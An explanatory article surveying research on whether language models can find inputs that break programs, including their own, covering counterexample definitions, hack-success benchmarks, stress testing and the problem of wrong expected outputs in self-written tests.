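# Whether AI models can find the cases that break their own solutions

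## What counts as breaking a solution

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, can write a computer program from a description in ordinary language, and they can also write tests for it. A test pairs an input with the answer a correct program should return, and a program passes if it returns that answer. In self-testing, one model writes both the program and some tests, runs the tests, and rewrites any code that fails.

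Self-testing can fail for two reasons that are easy to confuse. A model may be poor at breaking faulty programs, whoever wrote them. Or it may be worse at breaking its own, because the misunderstanding that caused the fault also affects its tests. Separate names for the two roles help distinguish these problems. The author model writes the solution, and the tester model tries to break it. In self-testing, the same model does both.

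### One faulty program and three tests

For example, a model might be asked for a program that takes a list of whole numbers and returns the second largest distinct value, or nothing if there is none. The model's program sorts the list and returns the second-to-last item. This fails when the largest number appears more than once, and it is roughly what anyone would write if they missed the word "distinct". Here are three tests for the program.

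| Input | Answer written in the test | Faulty program returns | Correct program returns | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [1, 2, 3] | 2 | 2 | 2 | Both programs pass |
| [3, 5, 5] | 3 | 5 | 3 | Only the faulty program fails |
| [3, 5, 5] | 5 | 5 | 3 | Only the correct program fails |

All three use a valid input, one that the task statement allows. A list containing a word would not be valid, so crashing on it would not make a program incorrect. The answer written in the test is the expected output, and software testers call its source the oracle. To check whether an expected output is right, experimenters compare it with the output of a reference solution, a program they accept as correct.

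The input [3, 5, 5] makes the two programs behave differently, whatever expected output the tester writes for it. *On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis, 2026) distinguishes between triggering a fault and detecting it. A test triggers a fault if it makes the faulty program behave differently from the reference solution. It detects the fault if, in addition, the faulty program fails the test and the reference solution passes. With 3 as the expected output, [3, 5, 5] detects the fault. If the tester writes 5 instead, the test still triggers the fault, but the faulty program passes and a correct program would fail. A failure caused by a wrong expected output is a false alarm.

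Coverage, the share of a program's lines or branches that a set of tests runs, is a common measure of how thorough the tests are, and it misses all of this. The faulty program has no branches, so [1, 2, 3] alone runs every line of it. In the experiments of Konstantinou and colleagues, where five models wrote tests for faulty programs, average line coverage was above 95% in most conditions, while the tests detected somewhere between 14% and 25% of the faults depending on the workflow. (A stricter measure counts how many deliberately altered copies of a program, or mutants, the tests can tell from the original.)

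### The condition in symbols

Write A for the candidate program and A\* for the reference solution. An input x breaks the candidate if

x is valid, and A(x) ≠ A\*(x).

Sinha, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Can Language Models Falsify?*, reach this definition from a more general one. A claim has the form "whenever the conditions H hold, the proposition P holds", and a counterexample is a case where H holds and P does not. For a program, H is the constraints in the task statement, and P is the proposition that the program solves the task. A short validator script checks whether x meets H, and running both programs on x checks P. In the running example, A([3, 5, 5]) is 5 and A\*([3, 5, 5]) is 3, so [3, 5, 5] is a counterexample.

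Experimenters differ on the details, which makes their figures harder to compare than they look. The inequality assumes a single right answer, so Sinha and colleagues dropped problems with several. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Verdict*, kept such problems and wrote special checking programs for them. Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *CodeHacker*, add a third requirement, that the judging system accept the reference solution's output on x. This guards against inputs that make the reference or the judge malfunction. They also count a crash, or a breach of the time or memory limit, as a failure, whereas Sinha and colleagues selected only programs that gave wrong answers. On the list [7], the faulty program looks for an item that does not exist and would crash in most programming languages. That crash would count as a success for the tester under *CodeHacker*'s rules but fall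 outside the scope of Sinha and colleagues' study.

The usual score is hack success, the share of faulty programs that the tester breaks with a valid input. The term comes from programming contests, where competitors "hack" each other's entries by finding inputs that break them. Shi and colleagues count a success if any of a fixed number of attempts works, so allowing more attempts makes success easier.

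The tester never has to know the right answer for any of this. Shi and colleagues deliberately have their model propose only the input and take the output from the reference solution, so that the model cannot invent a false output. This is a sensible way to study the search for inputs, but a model testing its own work on a new task has no reference solution.

### The four steps of self-testing

To catch its own mistake unaided, a model has to recognize that its solution may be wrong, find an input that exposes the fault, give the correct answer for that input, and use the result. It can succeed at some of these steps and fail at others.

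Rejecting a faulty program is easier than finding an input that breaks it. Deng and colleagues gave models a program and asked for both a verdict and an input to support it. One of their test sets has 1,046 hard cases, all of them faulty programs. Without tools, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B rejected 88% of these programs but found a breaking input for 11%. Rejecting every program would have scored 100% on the verdicts. On the harder part of a second set, where a third of the programs were correct, the same model's verdicts were right 65% of the time, slightly less often than if it had rejected every program.

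A test also needs the right expected output, and running the program being tested is not a reliable way to get it, because that only shows what the program does. The faulty program returns 5 for [3, 5, 5], so a test based on its output would record 5 as the expected answer. Chauhan, Rajput and Kosaraju (2026) produced this effect deliberately in *When Can Self-Play Fix a False Belief?* They trained a small model to misread "at most n" as "less than n", had it write tasks and programs to solve them, and took the answers from running those programs. At the start of one run, the answers followed the misreading on all 431 such tasks they could check. As they acknowledge, this is close to true by construction, since they had trained the misreading into the model's programs. It still shows that running code does not protect against a misreading already in it.

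*Coding Triangle* (2025) scores models' solutions on tests that the same models wrote, which gives some indication of how much wrong answers in the tests matter. When the model supplied both the inputs and the answers, pass rates were up to 40% higher than on the benchmark's real tests. When the model supplied random inputs and a reference solution supplied the answers, pass rates were at most 5% higher. The gap is large, but wrong answers may not explain all of it, because the two conditions also differed in how the inputs were produced.

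Using the result means repairing the program, discarding it, or choosing a different candidate. A false alarm causes harm at this step. For example, a model that relies on the test "[3, 5, 5] gives 5" will change a correct program into the faulty one.

### Why a failed search proves nothing

Dijkstra (1970), in *Notes on Structured Programming*, gave the best-known statement of the principle that testing can show that bugs are present but never that they are absent. His example was a circuit at his university that multiplied two 27-bit integers, for which there are 2^54 possible multiplications. At some tens of microseconds each, trying them all would have taken more than 10,000 years, so any feasible test covers a negligible fraction.

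"This program is correct" is a claim about every valid input, so a single failure refutes it, but passing some inputs doesn't show that the program handles the others. In the running example, a tester that draws three whole numbers at random between 1 and 1,000 will get a tie for the largest about once in 667 lists, so the faulty program would pass all of a hundred such lists about 86% of the time. The 1,046 hard cases that Deng and colleagues used were real programs that had all passed a contest site's standard tests before another user found an input that broke them.

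Testing can sometimes show that a program has no bugs, and a newsletter essay, *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence*, describes how. If a function has few enough possible inputs, one can try them all. One can also divide the inputs into classes, prove that a program that is right on one member of a class is right on the rest, and test one member of each. For example, sorting a list and picking an item from it depends only on how the numbers compare with one another, and three numbers can compare in just 13 ways, including ties. So 13 tests would be enough for three-item lists. Longer lists need more tests, and the proof about classes has to be done separately.

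Karl Popper built his philosophy of science on the asymmetry between proof and refutation. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains that Popper accepted that in practice one conflicting observation is never enough to refute a theory, because the observation may be mistaken. Similarly, when a program fails a test, either the program or the test's expected output may be wrong. A counterexample proves a fault only once someone has established that the input is valid and the expected output is right. In experiments, the validator checks the input and the reference solution supplies the expected output.

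A failed search still gives some information, and how much depends on the tester. Suppose half of all candidate programs are faulty. If a tester with a hack success of 10% finds nothing, the chance that the program is faulty drops from 50% to 47%. With a hack success of 80%, it drops to 17%. Published figures span about that range. The best model that Sinha and colleagues tested in early 2025 broke fewer than 9% of their programs, and the best that Deng and colleagues tested in 2026 broke about 82% of a different set. For self-testing, the calculation should use the tester's success on its own faults, which most experiments do not measure.

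### Whose code, and who appears to have written it

Many experiments ask models to break code that people wrote. Sinha and colleagues used 324 faulty contest entries by 304 programmers. This design measures whether a model can find a breaking input when it doesn't have to suspect the code or work out the right answer itself. None of the 324 programs came from the models under test, so the experiment cannot show whether those models do better or worse on their own mistakes. Sinha and colleagues still take their result as support for the idea, which may well be true, that models fail to repair their own code because they cannot find the mistakes in it.

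Code by other models is a little closer to a model's own code, since it contains the kinds of mistake that models make. Deng and colleagues built a set of 900 programs by five models and five human competitors, and used some of those five models as testers too. Their main results average each tester's score across all the authors' programs, so they don't show its score on its own programs separately.

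Only when a model tests faulty code that it wrote itself does an experiment measure self-testing directly. Konstantinou and colleagues did this: they had each model produce ten solutions per task, kept faulty ones, and asked the same model for tests. The resulting detection rate answers the practical question of how often self-testing works. It does not reveal whether a model is worse on its own code than on anyone else's. For that, each tester has to face each author's faults, and the comparison takes some care. These figures are invented:

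| | Model A's faulty programs | Model B's faulty programs |
|---|---|---|
| Model A as tester breaks | 40% | 60% |
| Model B as tester breaks | 50% | 70% |

Read across the top row, and model A seems to have a blind spot for its own mistakes. But model B also does 20 points worse on A's programs. A's faults are simply harder to find, as one might expect if A is the better programmer and only its subtle mistakes survive. Write h(T, P) for the share of author P's faulty programs that tester T breaks. The quantity to look at is

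h(A, B) + h(B, A) − h(A, A) − h(B, B),

which cancels out differences in the testers' skill and in the difficulty of the faults, provided these simply add up. In the table it is 60 + 50 − 40 − 70 = 0, so there is no penalty for testing one's own work. If B had broken 70% of A's programs it would be 20 points, and that penalty could belong to A, to B, or partly to each. A third tester would help to divide it. Barkhordar and Thapa (2026), in *Style, Not Self*, use a third model in this way to divide up the preference that two models show for their own code when they judge it.

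The remaining design varies only who appears to have written the code. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) showed models code either in a message from the user or as the model's own earlier reply, and asked them to rate it. Models rated the same code more favourably when it appeared as their own reply. On repairs to real software, the chance that a working repair outscored a broken one fell from 0.99 to 0.92, and to 0.89 when the model wrote and rated the code in a single reply. Merely stating who wrote the code made little difference. The ratings are evidence about whether a model suspects a fault, but Khullar and colleagues did not ask models for an input that breaks the code. A model that rates its own code too highly might still find one if told to look.

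The apparent author of a program can also differ from the actual one. Khullar and colleagues found the bias strongest when the model really had written the code, and they suspect that it somehow recognises its own work. But when Barkhordar and Thapa showed models short programs with no surrounding conversation and asked which were theirs, the answers were barely better than guessing, with a balanced accuracy between 49% and 58%. When models had to choose between two programs, they mostly picked the longer one as their own. So a model given its own program in a fresh conversation probably can't identify it as its own. It can still misread "second largest distinct value" the way it did the first time, and give 5 as the expected output for [3, 5, 5] when the correct answer is 3.

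## Finding an input that exposes a bug

Contest programmers who hack each other's entries have some standard methods for finding the few inputs that expose a subtle bug, and language models use the same methods.

### How a tester searches

The most direct way to find such an input is to read the code and look for an assumption that the task doesn't guarantee. The program in the running example assumes that the largest number appears only once, and a tester that notices this can write [3, 5, 5] straight away.

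Deng and colleagues describe a bug in a USA Computing Olympiad (USACO) submission that had received full marks. The task was to build an array in which certain stretches have a given minimum or maximum. The program stored the minimums in a list initially filled with zeros and later treated a zero as "no constraint", even though zero was also a legal minimum. Arbiter, a tester model that Deng and colleagues trained, identified this conflict and produced a test case that required a one-element array with minimum 0. The array [0] is a valid answer, but the program printed −1.

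A stress test takes less insight. The tester writes a script that produces random inputs and a slow program that solves the task by brute force, then runs the slow program and the suspect one on the same inputs until their outputs differ. Random lists of three numbers between 1 and 1,000 hardly ever break the running example, but lists of three numbers between 1 and 3 break it 44% of the time, because ties become common. To choose the inputs well, the tester therefore has to guess what might go wrong.

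Some bugs show up only on inputs too long for a model to write out, so the model writes a generator, a short program that prints the input. Another USACO entry that had received full marks grouped cows with identical strategies, then ran a loop of c² steps for every group of c cows. Arbiter compared this program with a brute-force solver on 2,000 random cases and found no wrong answers, so it examined running time next. It found the loop and wrote a four-line generator that prints 200,000 identical cows. The loop then needed 40 billion steps, and the program ran out of time.

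Arbiter could work this way because it had a sandbox, an isolated environment for running code. A sandbox lets a tester try out a guess on a tiny input before building a large one. Shi and colleagues' system, CodeHacker, does this routinely. For example, to check whether a program mishandles disconnected networks, it runs the program on two unconnected points. It also uses Python for calculations, such as checking whether an intermediate value would overflow a 64-bit integer.

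CodeHacker combines all of these methods with an attack on hashing, a shortcut in which a program compares long strings by short numerical fingerprints. The attack constructs two different strings with the same fingerprint. Shi and colleagues removed the parts one at a time. With GPT-5-mini as the underlying model, the full system broke 51.4% of the programs. It broke 49.9% without the code analysis, 50.1% without the stress tests and 51.0% without the hashing attack. Removing the loop that lets the model revise a failed attempt had the largest effect, lowering the figure to 46.6%. The methods seem largely able to substitute for one another.

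The model's own reasoning mattered far more. DeepSeek V3.2 broke 65% of the programs when it reasoned step by step before answering, and 24% with reasoning switched off.

### Checking that the input is allowed

The validators that check a tester's inputs can have bugs too. A validator that is too loose rewards the tester for crashing a program with invalid input, while one that is too strict rejects legitimate edge cases, such as a list with a single element.

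Shi and colleagues had their model test its own validators, first with illegal inputs that the validator might wrongly accept and then with unusual legal ones that it might wrongly reject. The system patched the validator whenever it misjudged an input. Human experts had to step in for fewer than 5% of cases, mostly on hard problems where checking the input is difficult. For example, a problem might specify that a network contains a route visiting every point exactly once, which can take a lot of computation to confirm.

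With the repaired validators, Shi and colleagues found that about 29% of the tests in CodeContests, an older collection of contest problems, broke their tasks' rules for inputs. Such tests can make a collection look better than it is. In a newer version of the collection, removing the few invalid tests lowered the share of wrong programs caught from 82.18% to 82.08%, because some of those programs had failed only on invalid inputs.

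### What models could do in early 2025

The first results were poor. In February 2025 Sinha and colleagues released REFUTE, a set of 324 wrong entries to contests on the site Codeforces. To make the set difficult, they preferred programs that had passed all the organizers' tests before another competitor "hacked" them by finding an input that broke them, then programs that had passed many tests before failing. They then had a model write a random test generator from the task statement alone, ran it for up to a minute on each of 403 programs, and dropped the 58 it broke. They also dropped 21 entries that contestants had deliberately made fail on one unlikely number, perhaps as bait for hackers.

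The best model, OpenAI's o3-mini at its high reasoning setting, broke 8.6% of the programs from a plain prompt. Sinha and colleagues estimated that o3-mini could solve 48.7% of the same problems from scratch. They inferred this figure from the model's reported Codeforces rating, without running it on the problems. Codeforces rates problems and competitors on one scale, and a competitor has an even chance of solving a problem with the same rating. The gap between the two figures is wide enough that models of the time were probably much worse at breaking these programs than at solving the problems, but how much worse is uncertain because the solving rate is a prediction.

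Models did not do much better when the prompt included the correct solution, even though they could compare it with the buggy program. The success rate of o3-mini rose from 8.6% to 9.3%, which is two more programs, and DeepSeek-R1's fell from 5.8% to 4.6%.

Running the correct solution helped more than reading it. In another condition, the models wrote a random input generator, and a script ran its inputs through both the wrong program and the correct one. DeepSeek-V3, a chat model, broke 15.1% of the wrong programs this way, up from 2.4% with a plain prompt. That is higher than any result Sinha and colleagues report for o3-mini, though they give no figure for o3-mini in this condition. When DeepSeek-V3 had to write its own slow solver to replace the correct solution, it broke 4.0%. Across the models, 35% of searches that relied on a model's own solver ended in a false counterexample, usually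 because the solver was wrong. Much of the models' apparent trouble finding inputs was therefore trouble recognizing which ones exposed the bug.

People do much better than models, at least on easier programs. In *Can LLMs Generate High-Quality Test Cases for Algorithm Problems?*, Yang, Kuang and colleagues (2025) collected 200 incorrect submissions for each of 500 Codeforces problems and tested whether people and models could find a single input that broke a given program. Experienced competitors succeeded 93.3% of the time, compared with 43.8% for Qwen3-32B, the best of 19 models. The human figure is rough because it comes from only two people and 20 problems, but chance alone is very unlikely to explain a gap of about 50 percentage points.

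In a second task from the same study, the tester saw only the problem and wrote tests to catch as many incorrect programs as possible. A single test written this way by Qwen3-32B broke 50.8% of them, a higher rate than when it could read the program it was trying to break. The same was true of 16 of the 19 models. Human experts broke 56.2% with a test written without seeing the code and 93.3% after reading it. The two tasks used different samples of programs, so the results are only roughly comparable, but reading the code seems to have helped the experts a lot and most of the models very little.

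The models also had particular trouble exposing slow programs. Qwen3-32B found a failing input for 52% of the entries that gave wrong answers, but only 21% of those that exceeded the time limit.

### Bugs in programs that models wrote

Those mistakes were all made by humans, but *VIBEPASS* (Bansal, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) had 12 models test 173 faulty programs that models had written for 76 contest-style problems. Each program passed between 10% and 90% of its problem's official tests. Inputs that broke the programs were therefore not very rare, since each program failed at least one in ten of its official tests.

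The tester knew that the program had a bug and had to supply both an input and the expected output. On average, 86% of the tests had a valid input, 64% had an input that triggered the fault, and 61% detected the fault because they also had the correct expected output. Most of the tests that failed had valid inputs that didn't trigger the fault. Models that found a triggering input rarely gave the wrong expected output, perhaps because a model that understands a bug well enough to trigger it can usually work out the correct output.

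The validity figures deserve some caution because a few of the successes may use illegal inputs. GPT-5-mini wrote the validators, and Bansal and colleagues checked that they accepted the official test inputs. This check can catch a validator that rejects legal inputs, but not one that accepts illegal ones.

In a second condition, the model had to decide for itself whether the program had a bug, and wrote a test only if it thought so. Average detection fell from 61% to 50%, and in about 60% of the failures the model had judged the program correct. The drop varied widely between models. Claude Opus 4.6, the best tester, fell from 80% to 75%, GPT-5 nano fell from 52% to 18%, and GPT-OSS-120B didn't fall at all. All 173 programs had bugs, so the results don't show how often these models would have reported a bug in a correct program.

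Models that had missed a bug often still couldn't find it after being told it was there. When Bansal and colleagues told models that a program had a bug, the models found it in 71% of the programs they had also rejected on their own, but in only 34% of those they had passed as correct.

None of this measures self-testing, because every tester faced the same pool of programs, whoever had written them. (Bansal and colleagues also had the models repair the programs, using tests from various sources.)

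### Whether better programmers make better testers

In Bansal and colleagues' figures for 12 models, the detection rate tends to rise with pass@1, the share of the problems that a model solved on its first try. The correlation between the two is 0.80, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 would be none. This is evidence against the paper's conclusion that the skill "does not scale with general coding ability".

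One very weak model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, accounts for some of this correlation. Without it, the correlation is 0.64, and with only eleven models the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.9. So the link might be weak, but these data don't show that it is absent. There are also plenty of exceptions. For example, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 92% of the problems and detected 69% of the bugs, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved only 58% and detected 71%.

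In *Beyond Problem Solving*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on a larger benchmark, UOJ-Bench, which they built from the Universal Online Judge, a Chinese site where programmers practise contest problems. The share of problems a model solved correlated at 0.97 with the share of difficult faulty programs for which it found an input that exposed the bug. Effort explains part of this correlation, since the two lowest-ranked models on both measures, Claude Opus 4.5 and Qwen3-Coder, wrote far shorter answers than the rest. Without those two, the correlation is still 0.93.

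The results for individual models fit this. Gemini 3 Pro broke 60% of the programs for problems it had solved itself, and 30% of those for problems it had not solved. Some of that difference must come from the problems, since those that are easier to solve are probably also easier to test. Still, the 30% means that a model can often break a solution to a problem it cannot solve.

These figures also suggest that breaking a program isn't generally harder for models than solving the problem. They imply that Gemini 3 Pro had solved the problems behind about 48% of the programs, and it broke 44% of them. GPT-OSS-120B's solving rate was about 19% and its breaking rate about 20%. On REFUTE, by contrast, o3-mini's estimated solving rate was more than five times its breaking rate.

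A model can still recognize a bug without being able to construct an input that exposes it, and vice versa. Xu and colleagues asked for both a repair and a breaking input on 216 programs. Gemini 3 Pro repaired 42 programs without finding a breaking input, and found breaking inputs for 37 that it couldn't repair. The researchers suspect that the model made some of the repairs out of habit. An experienced programmer who sees (a − b) mod m will add m inside the brackets to avoid a negative result, without working out an input for which b exceeds a.

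### Newer models on the same programs

UOJ-Bench takes its hard programs from the UOJ site's hacking system. A user who doubts a program with full marks can submit an input for it. If the input is valid and the program fails on it, the site adds the input to its permanent tests and rejudges every other full-marks program for that problem. Xu and colleagues took 1,046 hard programs from successful hacks and added 479 easier ones that had already failed the standard tests. With one attempt per program, the best of the eight models they tested, Gemini 3 Pro, found an input that caused a failure for 61% of the easier programs and 44% of the hard ones.

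Deng and colleagues later ran a newer group of models on the same programs. GPT-OSS-120B broke 20% of the hard programs in both studies, so the two setups appear to be equivalent. Claude Opus 4.8 broke 67% of the hard programs and GPT-5.5 broke 77%, both in a single answer and without running any code. Claude Opus 4.5 had broken 9% in the earlier study. Opus 4.8 also thought for much longer, writing about 54,000 tokens (short pieces of text, often words or parts of words) per program, while Opus 4.5 wrote 1,600. These figures don't separate the effect of greater ability from that of longer thinking.

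UOJ-Bench's hacking sets contain only faulty programs, so Deng and colleagues built USACO-Judge to include correct ones as well. It covers 39 problems from the 2026 USACO contests. Experienced competitors wrote a validator for each problem because the contest organizers don't publish theirs. Within the hard tier, the faulty programs are spread evenly from those that fail nearly all official tests to those that fail only a few. Deng and colleagues also removed duplicates and favoured programs with different structures, so that a model couldn't score well by exploiting one common mistake many times.

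The table gives results for both hard sets. The first three columns of figures show successive steps for the UOJ-Bench programs, each as a share of the cases that passed the previous step.

| Tester | Submitted an input generator | It ran and gave a valid input | The input broke the program | Hack success, UOJ-Bench hard | Hack success, USACO-Judge hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 83% | 80% | 30% | 20% | 37% |
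| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 80% | 85% | 32% | 22% | 42% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash with a sandbox | 60% | 96% | 86% | 49% | 65% |
| GLM-5.2 | 84% | 86% | 79% | 57% | 79% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 75% | 99% | 90% | 67% | 88% |
| GPT-5.5 | 89% | 98% | 88% | 77% | 92% |

The two strongest models are about equally good at breaking a program once they attack it. Claude Opus 4.8 finishes ten points behind the other on UOJ-Bench because it attacked fewer programs, accepting about a quarter of the programs as correct. For the best models, the main obstacle on this set is now suspecting that a program is wrong, rather than finding an input that breaks it. GPT-OSS-120B, by contrast, attacked most of the programs, but most of its valid inputs did not expose a bug.

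A more suspicious model would also accept fewer correct programs. On the hard tier of USACO-Judge, Claude Opus 4.8 accepted only 68% of the correct programs, while GPT-5.5 accepted 80%. GPT-5.5 also attacked more of the faulty programs, so greater suspicion alone doesn't explain the difference between the two models.

The sandbox more than doubled DeepSeek-V4-Flash's success on UOJ-Bench, even though the model attacked fewer programs. Its success per attack is high partly because a model that has searched and found nothing can accept the program instead of submitting a bad guess. In REFUTE, by contrast, o3-mini did slightly worse with a sandbox than without one. Xu and colleagues also saw little benefit from feedback when GPT-OSS-120B had ten rounds to break a program. But their feedback included only why the last attempt had failed and what the program had printed, and the model couldn't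 run its own experiments.

### Why these figures can't be set against REFUTE's

Models have improved at finding such inputs, but the gap between the 9% of early 2025 and the 77% or 92% of 2026 is not a reliable measure of how much. No model appears in both sets of results, and the programs differ in ways that would raise the later scores and in ways that would lower them.

REFUTE excludes faulty programs that a minute of simple random testing could break, a filter that neither of the later benchmarks applies. It also excludes programs whose only fault is using too much time or memory, but the later benchmarks include them. Many of the faulty programs in USACO-Judge fail a large share of the official tests, which makes them easier to break than most of REFUTE's.

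The hard programs in UOJ-Bench, however, had all passed their site's standard tests. Xu and colleagues found that only 42 of REFUTE's 324 programs had bugs that well hidden. UOJ-Bench is harder in that respect, yet newer models do far better on it.

The two later studies can be compared fairly on the 1,046 programs they both used, where the best single-attempt result rose from 44% to 77%. How GPT-5.5 would score on REFUTE is unknown, but a score near 9% would be surprising.

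### What many attempts can find

A tester can try more than once. Xu and colleagues took 100 of the hard programs and gave Gemini 3 Pro up to 100 independent tries at each. It broke 93 of them. The other seven mostly had faults that only a very specific input would reveal, or used randomness in a way that makes a breaking input hard even for an expert to construct.

They then had models try to break programs with no known fault, using 5,060 entries from the site's archive that still passed all the current tests. GPT-OSS-120B, with many attempts at each, broke more than 10% of them, so hundreds of programs that the site had accepted as correct were wrong. The rate for the whole site is probably lower, because the sample favoured problems with a history of successful hacks.

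Cost limits this approach. Even with GPT-OSS-120B, one of the cheapest models to run, 20,000 attempts cost about a dollar per program. Xu and colleagues estimate that checking a year of the site's submissions this way would cost about $100,000, compared with less than $500 for ordinary judging.

These experiments used the site's reference solution to identify the one input in a hundred that exposed the bug. A model testing its own program could run it on the same hundred inputs and would notice if it crashed or never finished, but it would have to recognize a wrong answer without the reference solution.

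## Knowing what the right answer should have been

Without a reference solution, a model that tests its own program has to work out the expected outputs from its own understanding of the task, which may include misreadings.

### How one misreading spoils both

The model that overlooked the word "distinct" in the running example would give 5 as the expected output for [3, 5, 5], so its faulty program would pass and seem more likely to be correct. Such a test is worse than no test, because if someone later fixes the program, the test will fail and make the fix look like a bug.

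If the model understood the task but carelessly wrote 4 as the expected answer, both the faulty program and a correct one would fail the test. The model may then damage a correct program, but it at least has a failure to investigate, which it wouldn't have if the test and the program shared a misreading.

Filtering the tests can make this worse. A common method is to run new tests on the current program and keep those that pass. Here that would keep "[3, 5, 5] gives 5" and discard "[3, 5, 5] gives 3", the only test that detects the fault. *Large Language Models for Unit Test Generation* (2025), a review of 178 publications, warns that expected outputs can agree with faulty programs and that filtering may discard useful tests. Scores for test-writing systems have the same problem. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) points out that a test with a wrong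 expectation passes on the faulty code and covers it, which raises a score based on passing and coverage.

### What the Coding Triangle comparison isolates

*Coding Triangle* tested several models, including DeepSeek-V3 and the reasoning model QwQ-32B, on problems from beginner contests on the Japanese site AtCoder. Pass rates rose by up to 40 points with a model's own inputs and answers, but by at most 5 points with random inputs whose answers came from a correct program.

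In the second condition every answer is right, so a faulty program can pass only if the inputs miss its fault. The 5 points therefore measure how much weak inputs alone inflate the pass rate. Wrong answers don't normally raise a pass rate, because a wrong expected output fails every correct program, and fails a faulty program too unless that program returns the same wrong value. So the other 35 points could mean either that the model's wrong answers often matched its program's wrong outputs, or that the inputs it wrote by hand were easier than the random ones. The second is plausible, since small inputs make it easier for the model to work out each answer itself. Running the hand-written inputs through the correct program would have separated the two explanations, but the experiment didn't do this.

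There is some evidence that models make the same errors in their tests as in their programs. According to *Coding Triangle*, most input-output pairs that models write directly are incorrect. If most of these tests were also incorrect, and their errors were unrelated to the program's, pass rates would have fallen sharply instead of rising. On some of the hardest problems, a model that could not solve the problem at all still wrote tests that its own program passed.

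Asking the models to check their tests again did not remove the problem. When they judged test cases they had written, most of their mistakes were accepting wrong cases as correct. QwQ-32B judged up to 90% of the official cases correctly, but all of those cases were right, so accepting every case would have scored 100%.

### How often the stated answer is wrong

In *Nexus* (2025), Huang, Du and colleagues gave models a description of a function and 20 fixed inputs, asked for the expected outputs, and compared these with the reference solution's outputs. The table shows three of their seven sets of tasks: HumanEval (short Python exercises), LiveCodeBench (contest problems) and ULT (more complex Python functions).

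| | HumanEval | LiveCodeBench | ULT |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano, single outputs right | 72% | 31% | 14% |
| GPT-4.1-mini, single outputs right | 80% | 46% | 20% |
| GPT-4.1-mini, all of a task's outputs right | 27% | 5% | 1% |

GPT-4.1-mini's errors on HumanEval cluster on particular tasks. It got all 20 outputs right on 27% of tasks, compared with the roughly 1% expected if it had an independent 80% chance of getting each output right. We would expect this clustering if many of the errors came from misunderstanding a task, but also if some tasks needed harder calculations.

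Huang and colleagues also examined GPT-4.1-nano's incorrect tests by hand and found that about 80% or more of the errors, depending on the task set, were in the output rather than the input. In *Quality Assessment of Python Tests Generated by Large Language Models*, Alves, Rocha and colleagues (2025) ran test suites written by three models of that period, including GPT-4o. Of the 151 errors they counted, 64% were failed comparisons with an expected result.

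Small models remain unreliable at working out the correct output for a test input. In *Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation* (2026), the expected outputs Qwen3.5-9B gave matched those of a panel of accepted programs for 59% of inputs on one set of tasks and 50% on another. For the older Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the rates were 44% and 28%. These figures overstate the models' accuracy because they include only inputs on which all the accepted programs agreed.

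Wrong expected results seem much less common when the tester can read correct code. Shi, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Coverage and Mutation*, had four models, including GPT-5.4, write 14,320 test files for complex Java functions, with the function's source code in the prompt. Only 623 of the files, about 4%, failed because of a wrong expected result, though many others did not compile or crashed before their results could be checked. The existing code was correct by definition in this experiment, so a model could get the expected output by working out what the code does. Doing the same with faulty code would copy the fault into the test.

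A missing detail in the specification can matter more than the model's skill. In one experiment in *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code* (2026), models tested reimplementations of functions from Python's standard library. A tester told to look for edge cases without the exact documentation caught 83% of the bugs but also rejected correct code 68% of the time. It had to guess at details such as how one function treats repeated spaces, and it often guessed wrong. With the documentation, the tester caught every bug and rejected no correct code. A third tester, told to maximize coverage, also rejected no correct code but caught only 37% of the bugs, because it kept to simple cases.

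A tester that looks for inputs that expose bugs tends to choose those whose right answers are least obvious. *Correct Tests Are Not Enough* (2026) describes the same problem in tests written from a specification alone, where rewarding inputs that distinguish good programs from bad ones can favor cases whose outputs are harder to work out.

Having a person review the expected outputs may not solve the problem. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026) found that developers judge these assertions poorly and with too much confidence.

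### Why models that find the input usually know its answer

These error rates seem to conflict with the VIBEPASS results. In the averages that Bansal and colleagues report, models gave the right output for 96% of the triggering inputs they found. The same averages imply that models gave the right output for only about 74% of the valid inputs that did not trigger the fault.

The 96% leaves out the cases in which the model failed to understand the bug, because those rarely produced a triggering input. The same failures probably caused many of the wrong outputs. A model told that a program is faulty looks for an input where the right answer differs from the program's. If it miscalculates the right answer, it will see a difference where there is none and submit an input that doesn't trigger the bug, with a wrong expected output.

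In *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026), models received fault-triggering inputs and a written specification, but the corrected test suites still detected at most about 30% of the faults. The researchers had filtered out trivial faults, leaving hard ones, so the two percentages are not directly comparable. Still, they suggest that finding the input and knowing its answer go together because both depend on understanding the fault, and that giving a model the input supplies only one of the two.

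The VIBEPASS testers also had two advantages over a model that tests its own work. They knew that the program was wrong, and in most cases they probably hadn't made the mistake themselves. A model that has missed the word "distinct" has no reason to test [3, 5, 5].

### Testing without a stated answer

A tester can check an output in several ways without first working out the right answer by hand, but each way still depends on something the tester believes about the task. *Fail-Aware and Explainable Test Oracle Prediction* (2026) notes that the most precise sources of expected behavior, such as formal specifications and trusted reference programs, are often missing in real projects, so a model usually has to write the check itself.

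A stress test takes its right answers from a slow brute-force program. *PGS* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which players pass a ball k times, each always to the same partner, and the task is to find the starting player that gives the largest sum of the players' numbers along the way. A model's program used a complicated shortcut that looked for cycles. The brute-force check simulated every pass whenever k was at most 100. With three players and four passes, the simulation gave 4 for one starting player and the program gave 5. The model then dropped its shortcut and solved the problem by another method.

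This works well when the fault lies in a clever algorithm, because the slow program doesn't contain that algorithm. It doesn't protect against misreading the problem. In the running example, a tester that missed "distinct" might write a program that deletes the largest number and returns the largest of the rest. On [3, 5, 5] this returns 5, the same as the faulty program. Slow programs can also have bugs, and these caused many of the false counterexamples in the REFUTE experiments.

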